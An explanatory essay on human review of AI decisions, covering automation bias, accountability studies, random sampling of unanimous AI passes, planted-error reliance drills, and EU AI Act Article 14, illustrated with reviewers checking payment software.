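Two reviewers stop fewer faults than one if both must object to block a release. Letting either reviewer block a release stops the most faults, and this rule suits payment software if the extra delays are tolerable. Adding a third reviewer of the same ability as an arbiter removes most of the false alarms but also lets through four faults that one of the first two had caught. A more careful arbiter would do better, particularly one who reads the code before learning how the panel voted.

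A compromise is to let any objection pause the release until someone resolves the specific concern. If the programmer suspects a double charge, the release waits until someone tests repeated requests, even if the programmer hasn't persuaded anyone else.

Reviewers have to be able to use their authority in practice. A programmer who has the right to block a change may still approve it if they expect a manager to complain about every delay.

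### When agreeing is easier than checking

Even a reviewer who feels no pressure to conform may have little reason to check. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this with a simple model of someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A person who cares only about their own expected payoff accepts the AI's answer when:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

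P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. γ (gamma) is the reward for a correct decision, β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for the effort of checking. If checking took no effort, the person would accept the AI's answer only when it was at least as likely to be right as their own. Because checking takes effort, the person can accept an AI answer that is less likely to be right than their own.

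For example, suppose a careful check takes six minutes and the programmer's personal stake in the decision (γ + β) is worth an hour of work to them, so the last term is 0.1. A programmer who would be right 95% of the time then does best by accepting the verdict of any panel that is right at least 85% of the time. If the stake were ten times as large, the panel would have to be right at least 94% of the time. A double charge may cost the company and its customers a great deal, but that affects this calculation only if the programmer shares in the loss.

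A company can narrow the gap by making checks quicker or by paying for independent work. Holstein and colleagues tested payments with 180 people who identified the objects in 30 distorted pictures with help from an AI. One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. Another earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they chose to solve the picture themselves and got it right. The last group could earn a larger bonus of £0.06, but only on pictures where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, but the bonus on every picture led some people to pursue the payment even when it hurt their performance.

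The targeted bonus would do little about unanimous errors, because it rewards effort where the AI is unsure, while catching a unanimous error matters most when all the systems are confident. A company could instead reward reviewers for faults they catch in randomly chosen cases. It would also have to count false alarms against them, or they would earn more by objecting to everything.

#### Does accountability make people check more?

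In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a flight simulator showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Later results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability removed the difference. An attempt to make airline pilots accountable, however, had no significant effect.

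Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision may not be enough to make them check an AI's recommendations more. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more than a control group did, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. One possible reason is that being told they are responsible affects people less than expecting to have to explain the decision to someone.

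What people are accountable for, and to whom, also matters. A National Academies chapter on accountability distinguishes judging analysts on how they reached a conclusion from judging them on whether it was right. It also distinguishes audiences whose views the analysts know beforehand from those whose views they don't. A programmer who answers to a manager known to want the release can satisfy that manager by approving it. The programmer has a better reason to read the code when they answer for the quality of the check to someone whose preference they don't know.

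### Reserving time for unanimous cases

Reviewers can't examine everything carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the time available.

When time runs short, reviews usually become more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. Hiring more reviewers only delays a shortage if the workload keeps growing. With growth of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years.

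One response is to send people only the cases on which the AI systems disagree, which is an efficient way to find errors. Kohli's panel disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and its majority was wrong on about 251 of them. The panel was also wrong on about 29 of the 319 unanimous items. People reviewing only the divided cases would therefore have seen about 90% of the panel's errors.

No one would see the other 10%, and the company could not know how many there were. The share could also be higher for a newer panel whose members more often make the same mistakes. Breast screening faces a similar problem when AI replaces one of the two readers and a second radiologist sees only the cases where the AI and the first reader disagree. In the review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière, programmes that used AI as an independent reader found about as many cancers as ordinary double reading (a ratio of 0.98, with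 a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.05). The loss may therefore be small, though most of these studies simulated the arrangement using old records.

Cancer screening programmes can also learn about some of the cancers that everyone missed, because those cancers cause symptoms before the next appointment. Companies often lack this feedback, so they need to look for missed faults deliberately.

A modest random sample can show how common faulty unanimous passes are. Suppose a panel unanimously passes 9,000 changes a month and people carefully examine 300 of them, chosen at random. If they find no faults and would have caught any present, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its unanimous passes are faulty. If reviewers catch only 75% of faults, the limit rises to about 1.3%.

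The sample is mainly for measuring how often unanimous passes contain faults. It covers one in 30 of these passes, so it would catch at most about one in 30 of their faults. To catch more, the company could also review every change that could do serious harm, such as those that affect how customers are charged. It should keep those results separate from the sample's, because high-risk changes may have more faults than the rest.

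The people who examine the sample should not know that the panel was unanimous, or they too may defer to it. If every case in the sample is a unanimous pass, reviewers could work out the verdicts even when they are hidden. Mixing in divided cases would prevent this.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Random samples contain few faults, so a company that relies on them can't quickly learn how many faults its reviewers catch. It can find out sooner by planting faults. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it.

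In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose similar tests for people who use AI. An organisation secretly adds mistakes to the AI's output, and users pass if they notice and reject them. The paper compares this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. It reports no trial of the drills, so it gives no evidence that they make people more careful.

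Suppose that a company plants 60 faults, each with unanimous passes from its AI panel, and reviewers catch 45. The catch rate is 75%. With only 60 cases, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.75, n is 60, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives a range of roughly 63% to 84%. If the panel made 29 unanimous errors per 1,000 cases, as Kohli's did, reviewers would let through about seven of them, and plausibly between five and 11.

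The interval assumes that the results are independent. If one reviewer supplied all 60, the interval would describe only that person. If ten reviewers supplied six each, it would probably be too narrow, because people differ in how readily they defer. A test of this size also can't detect small improvements. If reviewers caught 36 of another 60 faults with a different screen, the gap of 15 percentage points could be due to chance.

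#### Making planted errors realistic

A planted error is useful only if reviewers find it about as hard to catch as a real one. People in Beck's experiment caught wrong digits far more often than errors they could find only by applying definitions. A company that planted wrong digits would overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors if nearly all of the panel's errors were of the harder kind.

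The best test cases are probably faulty changes from the panel's own history that every system passed. The company can reuse them with their original comments, as long as the reviewers haven't seen them before. Hunter and colleagues suggest an easier method, instructing a model to give a convincing false answer. Their example is a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4o Mini. A model told to mislead may make different mistakes from one told to answer correctly, so these errors could be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

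The planted errors should also be rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a tenth of a reviewer's cases contain planted errors, the reviewer may become more alert than usual and the test will overstate the catch rate. At a rate of 1%, collecting results on 60 planted errors takes 6,000 reviews, about a month's work for 30 people who each do 200.

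Realistic drills also have risks. A planted fault in payment software could charge real customers if a reviewer approves it, so the system must block its release automatically. Hunter and colleagues say that some drills belong only in a separate training environment, with nuclear command as the clearest example. They also warn that employees may become anxious about being tricked or switch to AI tools that the company doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards and giving people who fail a simple warning at first.

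Someone can miss a planted fault without having relied too much on the AI. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that a person would solve better alone. A programmer who doesn't understand how banks handle repeated requests might miss the double charge with or without AI verdicts. A comparison group without those verdicts would help distinguish over-reliance from a lack of knowledge.

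#### Counting false overrides too

A test that counts only planted faults rewards suspicion. Here are two hypothetical reviewers who each examine 60 planted faults and 300 sound changes:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | 45 of 60 (75%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Sound changes blocked | 12 of 300 (4%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| In 1,000 changes with 20 faults: faults caught | 15 | 18 |
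| In 1,000 changes with 20 faults: sound changes blocked | 39 | 294 |

Reviewer B catches three more planted faults than Reviewer A but also blocks 255 more sound changes. In signal detection terms, Reviewer A is better at telling faulty changes from sound ones, and Reviewer B objects more readily.

Reviewers are often too suspicious. Participants in the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those cases. Drills could make this worse, because people who have just failed one may start to reject good advice. The company therefore needs someone to investigate a sample of objections and approvals to find out which of the changes that weren't planted for a drill were sound.

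### What the EU AI Act requires

European law already includes some of these ideas. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

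- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Reviewing ordinary payment software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the programmer's company would probably not have to follow these rules.

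Article 14 also has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so one doubtful reviewer is enough to prevent action. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

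The rule only partly protects independent judgment. Both people know that the system has proposed a match. The article does not require them to examine the faces before learning this, or to work without seeing each other's decision. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, one of the two can be the system's operator. If the second person sees that the operator has already confirmed the match, the second check could add little.

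These rules do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

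The standards could make a large difference, because Article 14 contains little about how to reduce automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that making people aware of the bias does not address causes such as poor design or the work setting. They propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias. Awareness had some effect in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, where people checked more after learning that the system could err. But training on automation bias only partly helped Skitka's students. Article 14 also doesn't mention the extra influence that several agreeing systems might have.

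### Can oversight rules do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make things worse. He argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make flawed or controversial algorithms seem acceptable because officials can point to the person overseeing them. That person may also take the blame when something goes wrong.

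The experiments on automation bias support the first objection, at least for people who get little time, feedback or help. They can't test the second, which is partly a claim about politics, but it could apply to the payment software. Because a programmer signs off each change, the company might release some it would otherwise consider too risky. If the programmer catches few of the panel's errors, customers will be less safe than if the company had recognised the risk and released fewer changes.

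Green proposes that a government agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then get a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. He does not conclude that governments should simply remove the human.

Johann Laux agrees that overseers are unreliable but sees this as a reason to design better institutions around them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he points out that democracies already expect officials to make mistakes or abuse their positions, and use rules to limit the damage. He derives principles for AI oversight from this tradition, such as requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms, making decisions collectively and keeping the process transparent. In a company, this could mean rotating reviewers,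 letting either of two people block a change and publishing the results of planted-error tests. Laux did not test whether these principles help reviewers catch more errors. The mammography research suggests that collective decisions help most when people judge separately first.

One could also reply to Green that weak oversight does little harm if the AI makes mistakes less often than people do. Naito answers that the total number of errors matters when they are serious. If an AI panel halves the error rate but the company releases three times as many changes, customers face 50% more faults.

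Planted-error tests could supply some of the evidence Green wants, provided the company runs them before relying on the panel and is prepared to change its plans if reviewers do badly. Good results would not answer the other half of Green's objection when the system is unfair or has the wrong purpose, because a reviewer who catches every error can only make such a system work as intended.
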